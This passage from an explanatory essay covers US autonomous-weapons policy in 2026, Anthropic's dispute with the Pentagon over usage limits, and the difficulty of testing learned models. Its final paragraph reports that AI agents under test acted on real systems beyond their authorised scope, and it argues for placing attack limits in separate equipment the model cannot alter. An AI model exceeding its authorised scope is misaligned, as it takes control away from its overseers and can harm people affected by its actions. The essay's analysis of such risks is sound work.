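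Commentators read this differently. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. EPIC, a privacy group, accused the government of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead saw the memorandum as part of a turn towards caution after a period in which the government had given AI companies a fairly free hand.

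Klare can cite the new memorandum's demand for controllability, while his critics can cite its demand for speed and its cancellation of President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, along with the accompanying guidance. That guidance had banned using AI to remove the human from the loop in nuclear decisions, so keeping a human involved now depends more on the 2025 act. On autonomous weapons, the new memorandum leaves the main decisions to whoever writes the new directive.

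In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance without announcing the change. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. With this warning, the military's own planners have given the main reason for loosening the rules. The same chapter acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

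Horowitz's account weakens the case for a large change, because a directive that prohibits nothing is unlikely to be keeping the military from autonomous weapons. He blames misunderstanding for most of the delay and wants the Pentagon to explain the existing policy better. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants an update, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A better argument for change is that the reviews may be too slow. If engineers in a war rewrite a drone's software every few weeks, as they do in Ukraine, three senior officials cannot easily examine every substantial change.

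Other critics think the directive was already too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks because it kept most of the 2012 policy. Congress could also pass rules into law, which the department could not waive or rewrite by itself, as it can the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved its own rules, though a committee's approval does not make them law.

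### The position in December 2026

The 90-day period ended on 3 September. Nearly two weeks later, Defense News still described the 2023 directive as the current rule. No replacement seems to have become public since, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. However, the department could have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting guidance in April.

Meanwhile it is reorganising how it buys and uses drones. In a speech on 30 September, reported in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. The team preparing it goes by the name Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November:

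- by 31 December 2026, confer with Congress about the command's powers;
- by 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander;
- by 1 October 2027, have the command ready for its first operations.

The command needs Congress to authorise it by law. If Congress does not act, the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", so it would probably develop or buy weapons as well as use them. The 2023 directive applies to every part of the department, but it makes the military services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting new weapons for review. An update would need to add the new command to that list. The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, which will make slow reviews less welcome.

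International rules are further off. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to work on an instrument on autonomous weapons until 2028, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single military power can hold up a strict text. The ordinary law of war applies in the meantime, but the American department's own directive gives its designers more detailed requirements.

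### Can a supplier withhold permission?

The company that supplies the software can also limit its use in autonomous weapons. Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the Defense Department on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in February that current AI models were not reliable enough to run weapons without people. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he accepted that military decisions belonged to the department. The department said that the law and its own policies already governed its operations, and that a contractor should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Officials also said that they did not want to use AI in either of the ways Anthropic objected to, so the two sides were partly arguing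 about who had the right to decide.

At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep it out of military contracts. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from the department's contracts while the litigation continued.

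The June memorandum turned the department's position into general policy. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. By then the department had other suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that in May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

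The United States had once been the supplier that held permissions, since it controlled the codes that unlocked its NATO allies' nuclear weapons. In 2026 the US government was the customer and Anthropic the supplier, and the government objected to being in the allies' position. The cases differ in that an elected government held the codes, while Anthropic is a private company.

A supplier's power depends on how it enforces its limits. A contract clause is a procedural rule, since the software will still run if the customer ignores the clause. Training a model to refuse certain requests comes closer to a technical gate, though a clever user may get round it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also revoke access by switching the model off.

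The department's case is strongest against the off switch. A crew under missile attack should not depend on whether a company's staff approve of the battle, and an enemy who broke into the company could use the same switch. The department's case against contract terms is weaker, because it knows the terms before it buys and can choose another supplier. Even so, a commander using five companies' models might have to remember five different sets of limits.

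Anthropic's argument is mostly about reliability, which testing could confirm or refute. The company also had reason to want more than a promise to follow existing policy, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite it.

### Rules for fixed programs and learned models

When the 2012 directive was issued, most weapons software consisted of rules written by engineers. The directive's section on testing, much of which survives in the 2023 version, requires further tests when a software change creates new "operating states" or new ways of moving between them. This suits a fixed program. A missile battery that can be off, on standby, ready or in automatic mode, for example, has 12 possible changes from one state to another, and testers can try them all.

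A learned model can go wrong without any change of state. For example, if the battery uses a model trained to tell missiles from airliners, it may be correctly in automatic mode when the model mistakes an airliner for a missile. Testers can find such errors only by showing the model many examples. If it correctly identifies 3,000 friendly aircraft in a row, they can be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000. As in the Patriot example, that could still mean up to 41 false alarms in a war like that of 2003. To be equally confident of fewer than one false alarm, they would need about 123,000 correct identifications in a row.

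Even that result would hold only if the aircraft in the war resembled those in the tests. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that a small change in the input to a statistical AI system can produce a very different output. He added that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached its recommendation. After Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003, British investigators could identify the criteria that were too broad, but a learned model may have no such criteria to find.

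The 2023 version addresses some of this by requiring that AI in weapons be robust against deception, that relevant staff be able to audit and understand the technology, and that testers confirm engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Before the military puts a reviewed weapon into use, there must also be a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, its data and how people use it.

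Whether the department can carry this out is less certain. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey does not establish that anyone broke the directive.

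Weapons that keep learning after deployment would be even harder to fit into these rules. Homeland Security News Wire points out that most AI systems are static, meaning they stop learning before they are used, so developers can at least test the version that will be deployed. A model that updates itself from battlefield data may no longer be the one officials approved, and an enemy could deliberately feed it misleading data. The directive requires a new senior review when the algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones, but many small updates could add up to a large change even if none was substantial on its own.

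Limits are easier to keep when they do not depend on the model's judgment. A timer that ends an attack after 20 minutes, or a stop that blocks launches towards a civil air corridor, works whether trained software or written rules choose the target. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that AI agents under test had acted on real computer systems beyond their authorised scope. These incidents are a reason to put the timer and the stop in separate equipment that the model cannot alter. The directive requires protection against tampering, but it mentions only "unauthorized parties", which seems to mean outsiders and not the weapon's own software.
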